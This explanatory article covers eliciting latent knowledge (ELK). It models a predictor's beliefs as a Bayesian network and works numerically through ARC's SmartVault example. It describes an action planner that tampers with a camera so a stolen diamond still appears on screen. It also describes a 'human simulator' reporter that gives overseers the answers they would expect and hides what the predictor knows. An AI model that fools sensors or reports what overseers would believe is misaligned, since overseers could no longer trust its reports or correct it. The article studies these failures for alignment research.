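# Bayesian networks as a model of what an AI system knows

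## What is a Bayesian network, and how can it stand for what a predictor knows?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, with numbers for the probability of each fact given the facts that point to it. Statisticians and computer scientists use these networks to reason about causes and effects, for instance to work back from a patient's symptoms to the diseases that may have caused them. AI safety researchers also use them as a simple model of what an AI system believes about the world, including beliefs that never show in its output.

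That use grew out of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose engineers train a system to forecast what a camera will record. To forecast well, the system may have to infer a lot about events the camera does not capture, and the forecast may not include any of it. ELK is the problem of getting the system to report what it has inferred. Nobody can reliably read a large trained system's beliefs from its internals, so it helps to start with an imaginary system whose beliefs are explicit, as they are in a Bayesian network.

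### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each node in the network stands for a variable, which may be a quantity or a yes/no fact. An arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y and means that the probabilities for Y depend on the value of X. Following the arrows can never lead back to the starting node. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has a single list of probabilities.

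Multiplied together, the tables give the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every complete state of affairs in which each variable has some definite value:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Any joint distribution can be written as a product of this kind if each variable is conditioned on all the variables earlier in the list. The network adds a claim about the world: once the values of a variable's parents are given, the other earlier variables make no further difference to its probabilities. The missing arrows are therefore as informative as the ones drawn. They also greatly reduce how many numbers are needed. A full table for thirty yes/no variables needs 2³⁰ − 1 independent numbers, a little over a billion, but if no variable has more than three parents, 240 are enough.

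To use the network, one conditions on what one has observed. This means keeping only the complete states that agree with the observations, throwing out the rest, and rescaling the survivors so that their probabilities again add up to one. The resulting distribution over the unobserved variables is the posterior. Take a network with two nodes, where an arrow runs from flu to fever. Let 5% of patients have flu, let flu cause fever in 90% of cases, and let 2% of the patients without flu run a fever as well. For a patient with a fever,

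$$P(\text{flu}\mid\text{fever})=\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.02}=\frac{0.045}{0.064}\approx 0.70$$

Although the arrow points from illness to symptom, we can still infer the illness from the symptom. The calculation is quick with two nodes but can become too long for any computer when there are very many. This will matter later, when we consider what a system can know.

### The SmartVault

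*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem through a story about a diamond. It was the first report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to make powerful machine-learning systems safe. In the story, the diamond's owner keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. Operating the actuators in the right combination can stop even sophisticated robbers, but the owner doesn't know how to do this, so an AI system runs them. The owner can watch the room through a camera.

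The central part of this system is the predictor, a trained model. Given camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, it forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the forecast outcomes look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A procedure then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast gets a good score from the second model.

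People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are too complicated, so people can judge them only by the forecast video. A sequence that scores well might keep the robbers out. It might also replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The forecast would still be accurate in that case, because the camera will show a diamond.

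Christiano and colleagues think more cameras are worth having but do not want to rely on them, because a system that plans well enough may get round any particular set. A human guard who visits the vault and writes a report is, for this purpose, another sensor, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the guard and write the report itself. Something is also plainly wrong if the diamond needs ever more sensors to protect it from the system meant to guard it.

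Their alternative is to ask the predictor. It correctly forecast the footage for a period when the footage no longer matched the room, so it probably represented internally that someone would tamper with the camera. They propose adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A truthful "no" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the trick worked. But training may instead produce a reporter that repeats what a human viewer would conclude from the video.

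"Latent" here means unobserved, and a variable can be latent for one party but not another. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, note that the ARC report leaves open whose point of view counts, and they choose that of whoever asks the questions. They give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but which stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In the vault, the presence of the diamond is latent for the owner. It may well be latent for the predictor too, which receives the same camera footage, so the predictor's advantage can lie entirely in what it infers. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human operator. Both have the same data, but only the drone can infer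 the shapes of objects from it.

Versions of this worry predate the SmartVault by at least a decade. The problem of matching the things in an AI's model of the world with the things in a human's is called ontology identification. The first write-up known to ARC is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), in which de Blanc asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the model in which its programmers defined that goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on related questions, and its *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Nate Soares on agents that must infer, from sensory data, a universe that contains the agents themselves. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, is the closest to the vault. It describes a program that correctly predicts the data from a webcam, but whose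 makers have no general rule for getting from its internals to the number of diamonds in the world. The post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a direct forerunner of the ARC report, gave the human and the AI separate probability distributions over possible histories of the world, and added a hacked camera. ARC described its contribution as a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard, with many possible approaches to it.

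### A vault with five nodes

Christiano and colleagues represent the predictor's beliefs as a Bayesian network with the action sequence at the top and the video at the bottom. The nodes in between range from broad facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, to fine details, such as the voltage on a particular wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the footage so far, computes the joint distribution of all the other nodes, and outputs only the part that concerns future footage.

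A network with five yes/no nodes is enough to show how much a predictor can know without that knowledge appearing in its output. The example below uses invented numbers and reduces the video to whether it shows a diamond.

- *a*, the action: either a routine one, *a*₀, or an unusual one, *a*\*.
- *R*, robbery: someone takes the diamond.
- *K*, camera tampering: someone makes the camera show a diamond whatever is in the room.
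- *D*, diamond present: true exactly when *R* is false.
- *V*, video shows a diamond: true if *D* or *K* is true.

Arrows run from *a* to *R* and *K*, from *R* to *K* and *D*, and from *D* and *K* to *V*. No arrow runs from *a* straight to *V*, because the action can change the picture only by way of the diamond or the camera. For a given action the general formula becomes

$$P(R,K,D,V\mid a)=P(R\mid a)\,P(K\mid R,a)\,P(D\mid R)\,P(V\mid D,K)$$

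The tables for *D* and *V* contain only zeros and ones, since those two nodes follow from their parents by definition. The remaining numbers are these:

| | Routine action *a*₀ | Unusual action *a*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a robbery | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Probability of tampering, if there is a robbery | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Probability of tampering, if there is none | 0 | 0 |

The four variables *R*, *K*, *D* and *V* have sixteen combinations of values, but only three of these have any probability. Multiplying along the formula gives their weights:

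| What happens | What the video shows | Under *a*₀ | Under *a*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery, camera intact | Diamond | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Robbery, camera tampered with | Diamond | 0.0001 | 0.9405 |
| Robbery, camera intact | No diamond | 0.0999 | 0.0095 |

The forecast for the unusual action adds up the two rows in which the video shows a diamond:

$$P(V=1\mid a^*)=0.05+0.9405=0.9905$$

The same sum gives 0.9001 for the routine action *a*₀. A search procedure that maximizes the probability of a diamond on the screen will therefore choose *a*\*, although the diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.05 under *a*\* and 0.9 under *a*₀.

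Now suppose that the owner looks at the forecast video for *a*\*, sees a diamond, and asks whether it is really there. In the predictor's network the answer comes from conditioning on the picture as well as on the action:

$$P(D=0\mid V=1,a^*)=\frac{0.9405}{0.9905}\approx 0.95$$

So the forecast looks safe, but the posterior probability of theft is about 95%, almost unchanged from 0.95 before the video. Under *a*\*, the screen shows a diamond 99% of the time after a theft and every time the diamond is safe, so seeing one is very weak evidence of safety. Under the routine action, the same picture is strong evidence of safety and lowers the probability of theft from 0.1 to 0.0001/0.9001, or roughly one in nine thousand.

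The figure 0.9905 alone is not enough to show this. Another vault might have very good locks, a camera that nobody can touch, and a 0.0095 chance of robbery. Its predictor would also forecast a diamond on screen with probability 0.9905, but in its network a diamond on screen would guarantee a diamond in the room. Both predictors output the same number, yet given a diamond on screen, one is nearly sure of theft and the other rules it out. That difference is the latent knowledge the owner wants to extract.

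A real predictor would be a neural network with no labelled nodes, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to reason more messily, with shortcuts, different models for different situations and methods that nobody has thought of. They use the Bayesian network as a test case because they want a method of training honest reporters that works however the predictor thinks. A predictor could conceivably think by inference in such a network, so a method that fails there fails by their standard. They also think a messy predictor would likely do something like such inference some of the time, and they see no reason why the mess should make honesty easier to obtain. They say their arguments carry over directly to richer probabilistic models, and less obviously to predictors that do not work with probabilities in this way. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions with rewards of up to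 $50,000, also treats the network as one case among several. Another is a predictor that deduces its conclusions from premises generated by a neural network.

### What "knows" means here

In the five-node network, saying that the predictor knows the diamond is gone means that, given the action and the video, the posterior assigns most of its probability to *D* being false. This is a loose use of "knows", because a probability of 0.95 falls short of certainty, and because ordinary knowledge has to be true, whereas a posterior is only as accurate as the tables used to compute it. Friedl and colleagues, who remark that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, keep the everyday word and formally represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world.

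For a trained neural network, though, someone first has to decide what counts as having the belief, because ARC's statement of the problem depends on the word "knows". ARC defines a solution as a way of training a model that can answer questions in natural language, runs about as fast and predicts about as well as the original, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of "knows", but they offer informal criteria for judging whether a model that gave a bad answer knew that another was better.

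Some of the criteria concern the question, which must be about something definite in the world that has observable effects people roughly understand. Its competing answers must also be far apart. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly robbery, but it is unclear whether replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is, so a model's wrong answer about that case would prove little. The model must also fully understand how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about diamonds and robberies in hypothetical situations, so that a wrong answer can't be excused as a misunderstanding of the question.

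The main criteria concern the model's computation. Some feature inside the model must correlate robustly with the fact, and this correlation must cause the model's lower loss (the penalty that training imposes for bad predictions). In the particular case at issue, the model's output must also do much better in the world as it is than it would have done if the other answer had been true, and it must do so because of that same feature.

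Suppose the penalty in the vault example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever the camera then records, which is a common choice. Under *a*\*, when a diamond appears on the screen, the good predictor's penalty is −ln 0.9905, or about 0.01. A predictor that still expects the robbery but treats interference with the camera as a one-in-a-thousand event would give a diamond on screen a probability of only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, and its penalty would be 2.98. Tracking the tampering therefore lowers the penalty, and tampering in this vault happens only when the diamond has gone.

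One forecast is still weak evidence of what a predictor knows. A predictor that missed both the robbery and the tampering, and kept using the routine numbers, would forecast a diamond with probability 0.9001 and receive a penalty of only 0.11, because its two mistakes nearly cancel. Its penalty would be large only for other actions, such as one that lets the robbers in and leaves the camera alone. A table that stored 0.9905 next to *a*\* would match the good predictor's penalty for that action exactly, even if nothing in the table tracked the diamond. The criteria therefore require a feature inside the computation and its contribution to the loss, as well as good forecasts.

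Christiano and colleagues do not present the criteria as necessary conditions, and they admit that they could not test them on an arbitrary system. Until someone solves the problem, they write, human judgement has to decide whether a model really knew. They can accept this because they use the criteria to show that a proposed training method would fail in an imaginary case that meets all of them. If the predictor foresees the swap in detail and the reporter says that the diamond is safe, hardly anyone will dispute that the system had the information. Certifying that a method had succeeded on a real network would be harder, because somebody would have to find the feature and show that the network's predictions depended on it.

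## How does the model separate what the AI knows from what a human would believe?

The five-node model of the vault contains only the predictor's beliefs. To describe an owner who draws the wrong conclusion from the video, the model also needs the owner's beliefs, so Christiano and colleagues give the human a Bayesian network too. A reporter can take its answers from either network. In ordinary cases both networks give the same answer, so a reporter that uses the human's looks as good as one that uses the predictor's.

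### The test case

The first video shows what happens before the vault acts, and the second shows what happens afterwards. The predictor forecasts the second video by inference from the first video and the action. If it predicts a diamond on the screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in the joint distribution over its other nodes, even if no one inspects those nodes.

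Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as two stages. The first works out what is going on, and the second turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output attached to the first stage, so it has access to everything the predictor has worked out. A real model may not divide so neatly. It also could not output a full distribution over videos, since there may be 2^1,000,000 of them and no computer could list a probability for each. The argument only requires that the predictor produce a forecast video and that its other nodes have probabilities to go with it.

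The model includes a human because people must label the reporter's training cases. For each case, a person sees both videos and the action sequence, infers a joint distribution over the nodes of their own network, and uses the relevant nodes to answer the question. A question about the diamond might involve one node for its location and another for the state of the camera.

People differ in what they understand, and Christiano and colleagues treat the human network as an informal combination of everyone's. In its call for solutions, ARC defined it more broadly, to include everything people could learn with help from AI assistants that design experiments and check arguments, within the budget for training those assistants. So the human in the test case may be very well informed. The hard cases are those where the predictor's network accurately reflects some feature of the world that even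 this larger human network leaves out.

### Two ways to answer a question

The reporter has to answer in the human's terms, by assigning probabilities to the values of the human's nodes. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that do this in different ways, which they call the direct translator and the human simulator.

A direct translator computes the values of the human's nodes from the predictor's. In the SmartVault example, the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The translator searches these points for the diamond, then checks which of the human's descriptions fits its location.

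Since the predictor is uncertain, the reporter has to translate a whole distribution. Write *z* for a complete assignment of values to the predictor's nodes, *h* for a value of the human's node, *f* for the function that turns *z* into a value of that node, and *o* for the observations, meaning both videos and the action. The direct translator's probability for *h* is

$$P_{\text{translator}}(h\mid o)=\sum_{z:\,f(z)=h}P_{\text{predictor}}(z\mid o)$$

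The probability of a human state *h* is the sum of the probabilities of all the predictor's states that correspond to *h*. Suppose the predictor assigns a total probability of 0.60 to the states with the diamond in a robber's pack, 0.35 to those with it abroad, and 0.05 to those with it in the vault. The human's node gets the same three numbers, so the probability that the diamond is in the vault is 5%. The test case assumes that a suitable function from the predictor's states to human states exists, but we can't assume this for a real system.

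The function can discard a great deal of information. Christiano and colleagues also imagine cameras that watch people, and list ways a scene could look normal when it isn't. The data may not come from the camera at all, the camera may point at a moving picture, or actors may have replaced the people. The human may have no concept for some tricks. Christiano and colleagues do not ask the reporter to explain such a trick, and would let it attribute the events to chance, but it must not tell the owner that the ordinary explanation holds.

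A human simulator carries over only the first video, the action and the forecast of the second video. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude:

$$P_{\text{simulator}}(h\mid o)=P_{\text{human}}(h\mid o)$$

The human simulator still depends on the predictor, because it needs a forecast to interpret, but its account of what happened between the action and the picture comes entirely from the human's network. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator as filling in what the human *would* believe. "Should" is relative to the predictor, so if the predictor is wrong about a plan, an honest translation passes the mistake on to the owner.

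The post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that it is a misunderstanding to think of a "human simulator" as a reporter that studies people in order to please them. It considers a system with no predictor, which people train on questions paired with correct answers. To predict what a person would answer, the system has to reason as the person does, and once it can do that, the extra step of predicting the person doesn't help. So it may just learn to work out the answers. The post acknowledges that errors in the training answers would change this, since a system that predicts what people think would reproduce the errors too.

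Even if trained on perfect answers, such a system could not handle much harder questions, because it never had to learn how. The post therefore treats the human simulator as one of many possible reporters that do their own reasoning instead of reading the predictor. This fits the formula above, which has no term for approval. A reporter designed to find the diamond, but limited to reasoning with the human's network, would give the same wrong answer as one designed to please the owner.

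### The two reporters in the vault

Suppose the owner's network has the same nodes as the predictor's: robbery *R*, camera tampering *K*, diamond present *D*, and video shows a diamond *V*. The owner can't tell what difference the action makes, so for every action the owner uses a probability of 0.1 for a robbery and 0.001 for tampering if there is a robbery. The predictor uses the same probabilities for the routine action *a*₀, but uses 0.95 and 0.99 for the unusual action *a*\*.

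On seeing a diamond on the screen, the owner therefore reaches the predictor's posterior for *a*₀,

$$P_{\text{human}}(\text{gone}\mid V=1)=\frac{0.0001}{0.9001}\approx 0.0001$$

and a human simulator gives this answer whatever the action was. A direct translator gives the predictor's posterior. Its translating function is trivial here, because both networks have a node for whether the diamond is present.

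| Action | What the video shows | Probability that the diamond is gone: direct translator | Probability that the diamond is gone: human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, *a*₀ | Diamond | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Routine, *a*₀ | No diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Unusual, *a*\* | Diamond | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| Unusual, *a*\* | No diamond | 1 | 1 |

The two reporters agree exactly about *a*₀, since they do the same calculation with the same numbers. They also agree about *a*\* when the screen shows no diamond, because nobody in this vault can remove a diamond from the picture while it is still in the room. They disagree only when the screen shows a diamond after *a*\*, which happens in about 9,905 of 10,000 runs. The real diamond is gone in about 9,405 of those, but the human simulator's answers would lead the owner to expect about one theft among them.

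ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later, informal account of its research, describes the task as distinguishing forecasts in which the diamond will actually remain from those in which tampering will only make it appear to remain. Both networks here include both possibilities. For *a*\*, the predictor gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.9405, and the owner gives them 0.9 and 0.0001. So the owner considers camera tampering possible and is wrong only in greatly underestimating its probability.

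The comparison is fair only if both reporters answer about the same video, so the direct translator must condition on the forecast video as well as on the action. Before anyone looks at the forecast for *a*₀, the predictor's probability of theft is 0.1. An owner who has seen the diamond on the screen puts it at about 0.0001. A reporter that gave the first figure would contradict the owner, even though the predictor and the owner have identical beliefs about *a*₀. For *a*\*, conditioning on the video makes almost no difference, since the probability of theft is about 0.95 either way.

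The choice of reporter can determine whether the diamond stays in the vault. Suppose the owner accepts a forecast only if it shows a diamond and the reporter puts the probability of theft below 1%, and the search picks the action most likely to pass. Action *a*₀ passes with probability 0.9001 whether the reporter is a direct translator or a human simulator. With a direct translator, *a*\* never passes, so the search picks *a*₀. With a human simulator, *a*\* passes with probability 0.9905, so the search picks *a*\*, as it did when there was no reporter, and the diamond stays in the vault only one time in twenty. Christiano and colleagues also conclude that a human simulator brings back the incentive to tamper with the sensors whenever doing so would fool a person.

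Becoming more suspicious in general would not help the owner. If the owner thought that half of all robberies involved tampering, the probability of theft given a diamond on the screen would rise to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, for both actions, and the owner would reject the good plan along with the bad one. To tell the two plans apart, the owner needs probabilities that depend on the action, and only the predictor has those.

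The full test case can be much harder than this vault. ARC allows the two networks to differ so much that any correct translation between them is very complex. It also allows tampering that the predictor foresees but that doesn't look suspicious in the human's network. In some of ARC's cases, no further action would reveal that the diamond isn't safe, because the camera and actuators are connected to a convincing simulation instead of the world.

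### Would a real predictor work like this?

Christiano and colleagues accept the obvious objection that no trained neural network will turn out to be one large Bayesian network, and they expect real predictors to be messier. The predictor in their test case is trained in the usual way by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters little by little to improve its predictions. They do not propose building it out of labelled nodes. They suppose that it has learned to do Bayesian network inference internally, but the training methods ARC proposes do not rely on this supposition.

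The defence of the test case comes from the research method, a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a world in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works, and the builder says what the ideal reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may ask for more details and try to show that the breaker's world is inconsistent or implausible. If that doesn't work, the builder has to find another method.

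The method is meant to work however the predictor thinks, so the breaker does not have to show that the imagined world is likely. A predictor that does inference in a Bayesian network is logically and physically possible, so the method has to work for it too. Christiano and colleagues set this aim because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because simple imaginary systems let them discard a bad idea without waiting for an experiment.

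They take the test case seriously partly because they think real predictors probably do something similar some of the time. They have also considered several other simple cases and report that similar counterexamples apply to all of them. They think it would be odd for a reporter to work with realistic predictors but fail with this one, where they can at least describe what an honest reporter would do. In their view, honesty is no easier to obtain from a messy system, but the failure may come later. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works until the predictor's Bayesian network has 10⁹ parameters. The same method might work on a messy system until it had 10¹² parameters, because most of those would not belong to any single model in which the system does inference.

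These are judgements about systems that nobody had yet examined in this way, and they are weaker than the argument from the worst case. It may not be odd for a method to work on real networks but fail in the test case, because real networks might store facts in a regular way that makes them easy to read. A method could depend on that regularity, which an arbitrary Bayesian network need not have.

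The assumption about the human needs a separate defence. Christiano and colleagues concede that people's picture of the world is not a Bayesian network and that human learning is much more complex than changing one. An appeal to the worst case is also less convincing for humans than for future AI systems. Nobody knows which AI designs will come about, so there is reason to prepare for many, but people already exist, and a method only has to work for them. Christiano and colleagues reply that the builder may point to any important feature of human thought that the simplification leaves out, and the breaker must then produce a case that includes it.

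In the vault example, the human simulator needs only a rule that predicts what a person would say from the action and the video. How people think doesn't matter, as long as they are confident that the diamond is safe when they see it on the screen. The direct translator needs more, because people must have definite concepts for it to translate into.

The contrast between the two reporters also makes sense without a Bayesian network. Christiano and colleagues observed in 2021 that large language models contain some computations that people can recognize and many that they can't. They wrote that if models become harder to understand as they improve, it will be increasingly unclear whether a model is using words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. The Bayesian network adds exact figures, 0.95 for an honest answer and 0.0001 for a human-like one. With a language model,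 nobody has the honest figure to check the answer against.

### What a counterexample can show

The defence justifies using the two networks to refute a claim that some training method always works. In the vault example, a method that rewards only agreement with the owner about *a*₀ gives both reporters the same score, so a good score does not guarantee an honest reporter. The example does not show how likely training is to produce the human simulator, and it is not evidence that any existing system contains such a network. Finding out how a particular system thinks would require studying that system.

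How much a counterexample matters also depends on the standard one accepts. An engineer who needs a reporter for one system might reasonably choose a method that fails in the test case, given good evidence that the system works differently. Christiano and colleagues also disregard some conceivable failures. They exclude a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they think realistic techniques for discouraging needlessly odd solutions would prevent it. They accept counterexamples that seem unlikely, as long as they are plausible. Even their worst-case argument therefore relies on some judgement about what training can produce, and a critic could accept the logic of the game but dispute that judgement in a given case.

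A method that passed the test would still be unproven, because it might find the right translation for a predictor that does inference in a fixed network but fail with one that learns while it runs. ARC advised contest entrants not to worry about predictors that learn in this way, because the problem already seemed hard without them. If a method worked in the simple cases, Christiano and colleagues would move on to messier systems, and they expect to need experiments eventually.

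## Can training select a reporter that reads the predictor's own network?

Christiano and colleagues start with the simplest way to train a reporter, which is to ask it only questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. People answer questions about each case, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The hope is that the reporter will stay honest about plans that nobody can follow.

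A direct translator and a human simulator score equally well on such questions. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it repeats them. In 2021, ARC mostly set such mistakes aside because it saw several ways to make them rare and thought the problem was hard enough without them. To favor the direct translator, a developer can look for training cases that the human simulator gets wrong, or penalize some feature that only the human simulator has.

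### Better training data

A person who knows more than the viewers do can provide better labels. A trusted operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the viewers, and then labels the cases. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets this case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right if the predictor has worked out what the operator did.

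But the operator and the observer have the same network and differ only in which parts they have thought about. A reporter could do inference in that network more thoroughly than any observer, check all hundred weaknesses and find number 9. Perfect inference would take far too long, but the reporter only has to do as much as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecast a normal picture, it must have found the weakness, so the reporter can find it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. Training on the operator's labels therefore no longer favours the direct translator over this thorough human simulator. The simulator fails later, when the vault uses an attack that the human network has no nodes for. ARC's example is an attack that corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people don't know.

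People could try to add the missing nodes by doing more science with the help of AI assistants. Several proposals would train these assistants only on tasks that break down into pieces a person can check. Christiano and colleagues assume that this works and that the assistants report their findings honestly. In their counterexample, science may still need more computation than gradient descent to discover the same facts, because gradient descent builds the predictor's network by keeping whatever improves the forecasts, while science adds only what people can understand. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does may take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold.

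ARC wants a solution that needs little more compute than training the predictor alone, so the science may have to stop before it catches up with the predictor. A reporter could then do inference in the best network that people had reached by that point. It would answer every question correctly as far as anyone could check, but it would miss tampering that relied on anything beyond that network. Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible. They had no argument that people can learn by science whatever gradient descent can learn, with similar resources, which would defeat the counterexample.

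Imitative generalization tries to close the gap by searching directly for a better human network. The procedure considers possible changes to the network, learns to predict what forecasts people would make after adopting each one, and picks the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. An operator who adopts the chosen network can then label cases that science would not have explained in time.

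The network with the best forecasts may have no node for a diamond or a robber, or a node with one of those names may come to stand for something else. With this ontology mismatch, the operator can forecast the video but can't tell whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues think people might quickly recognize the right translation if they could watch the network at work. But to train a reporter, someone has to specify what makes a translation right, and more labels alone are not enough for that.

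### Penalties on the reporter

A penalty adds a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{question-answering loss}+\lambda\times\text{penalty}$$

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same question-answering loss, so training selects the one with the smaller penalty. If the labels contain errors that the human simulator copies, the simulator has the lower question-answering loss, and training selects the direct translator only if the simulator's extra weighted penalty is larger than that advantage.

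A direct translator can have a shorter description than a human simulator when the predictor's network is small. The human simulator has to contain the whole human network and a procedure for inference in it. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's network, and very few such rules if it answers a single question. In the five-node vault, the rule for the diamond is to read the node *D*. But the predictor's network can keep growing while the human network stays the same size. If the predictor reasons about molecules, then atoms, then fields, the rule for counting the people in a room gets longer at each step, and eventually the human simulator has the shorter description.

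ARC made this argument precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1000 × 1000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The length of the rules people expect objects to follow grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator is therefore simpler than the direct translator, even though the predictor's own rules are short.

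**Computation time.** A human simulator must do inference in the human network to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. But reading the results still takes time, because in a network with 10¹³ nodes, almost any answer might involve looking at a great many of them. If inference in the human network took a fixed amount of time, a big enough predictor would again give the human simulator the advantage.

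Inference in the human network need not take a fixed amount of compute, though, because the world contains inference problems of every difficulty. The direct translator could keep its advantage if training included questions that are very hard to answer from the human network but that the predictor has already solved. Such questions are hard to find. For example, decrypting a message without the key is hard for the human simulator but just as hard for the predictor, so the direct translator gains no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of training questions would work, and they left this for further research.

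In the vault example, the predictor computes the video last. A direct translator reads an earlier node, the one for the diamond, while a human simulator needs the finished video. ARC considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation that goes into the values it reads, as well as for its own. In one version, the reporter receives only the random numbers from which the predictor generates a particular history. It then has to recompute any value it uses, and later events take more computation. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. The direct translator can stop at the theft, but the human simulator has to continue until it has computed whether the viewer will see the rip.

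This advantage disappears if the reporter can determine what the viewer will believe before it can determine what is true. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, then may or may not take the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, no viewer will suspect a theft. The fastest reporter would stop as soon as it could show *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that viewers will think so, and would answer "safe" in both cases. Training can select this reporter if the shortcut ever saves time on the training cases.

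**Number of compatible predictors.** ARC proposed penalizing a reporter based on the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A human simulator reads only the videos and the action, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. A direct translator works with very few predictors. It might check whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. ARC reasoned that translation rules also contain information about the predictor, so a description of the predictor and its direct translator together might be hardly longer than a description of the predictor alone.

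A human simulator can get around this penalty by storing a copy of the predictor. Before each answer, it compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor with the copy and gives a nonsense answer if they differ, so it works with only one predictor. The copy takes a lot of space if the predictor's rules are long. It takes almost none in the Game of Life, because the same short rules apply to every cell. ARC did not consider the question completely settled. A realistic predictor also has to describe the initial state of the world, including the people in it, and that description can't be short.

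Answers that look reasonable one at a time can still form a suspicious pattern across cases. In ARC's example, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops a robber and a separate 1% chance that the sensors are tampered with, and the diamond looks safe if either happens. Some plans have a harmless-looking property, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory. This property raises the chance of tampering to 49%, and the predictor's network accounts for this. People notice the property but still put the chance of tampering at 1%. For these plans, the predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while people give it only 2%.

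A human simulator takes its forecasts from the predictor and its explanations from the human network. Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human network considers protection and tampering about equally likely, and it almost never posits both, since one is enough to explain the picture. Over many plans with the property, the answers add up as follows:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
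| Sensors tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| Robber stopped | 1% | 25% |
| Both, according to the answers | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

ARC's text gives the human simulator's third figure as 0.5%, but its other numbers imply 0.25%. With either figure, the human simulator's answers imply that protection and tampering coincide far less often than they would by chance, though nothing in the vault would cause this. The pattern arises because the answers come from a different network than the forecasts do. Penalising this pattern would favour the direct translator.

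A cruder check could mislead the owner. In the five-node vault, the human simulator's answers about the unusual action *a*\* imply an average theft rate of about 0.9905 × 0.0001 + 0.0095, or roughly 1%, compared with 10% for the routine action. The answers are consistent with each other and make *a*\* appear to protect the diamond very well.

Training could also produce a reporter that finds suspicious correlations and adjusts its answers to remove them. The right adjustment depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, and running the full predictor to find out would take a lot of computation. ARC imagines using a model of intermediate size instead. If the human network has size *N* and the predictor's has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal many of the human errors with negligible computation. Christiano and colleagues called this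 argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

In 2021, ARC was most hopeful about combining these ideas. For example, a strong enough penalty on computation might force even a bad reporter to contain a direct translator along with some misleading shortcuts. Imitative generalization might then separate the two, so that people could keep the translator and drop the shortcuts. Another idea was to distinguish reporters by why their answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own nodes are, while a human simulator searches for a story that makes its answers consistent. ARC had no definition of such a reason. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem can be solved at all.

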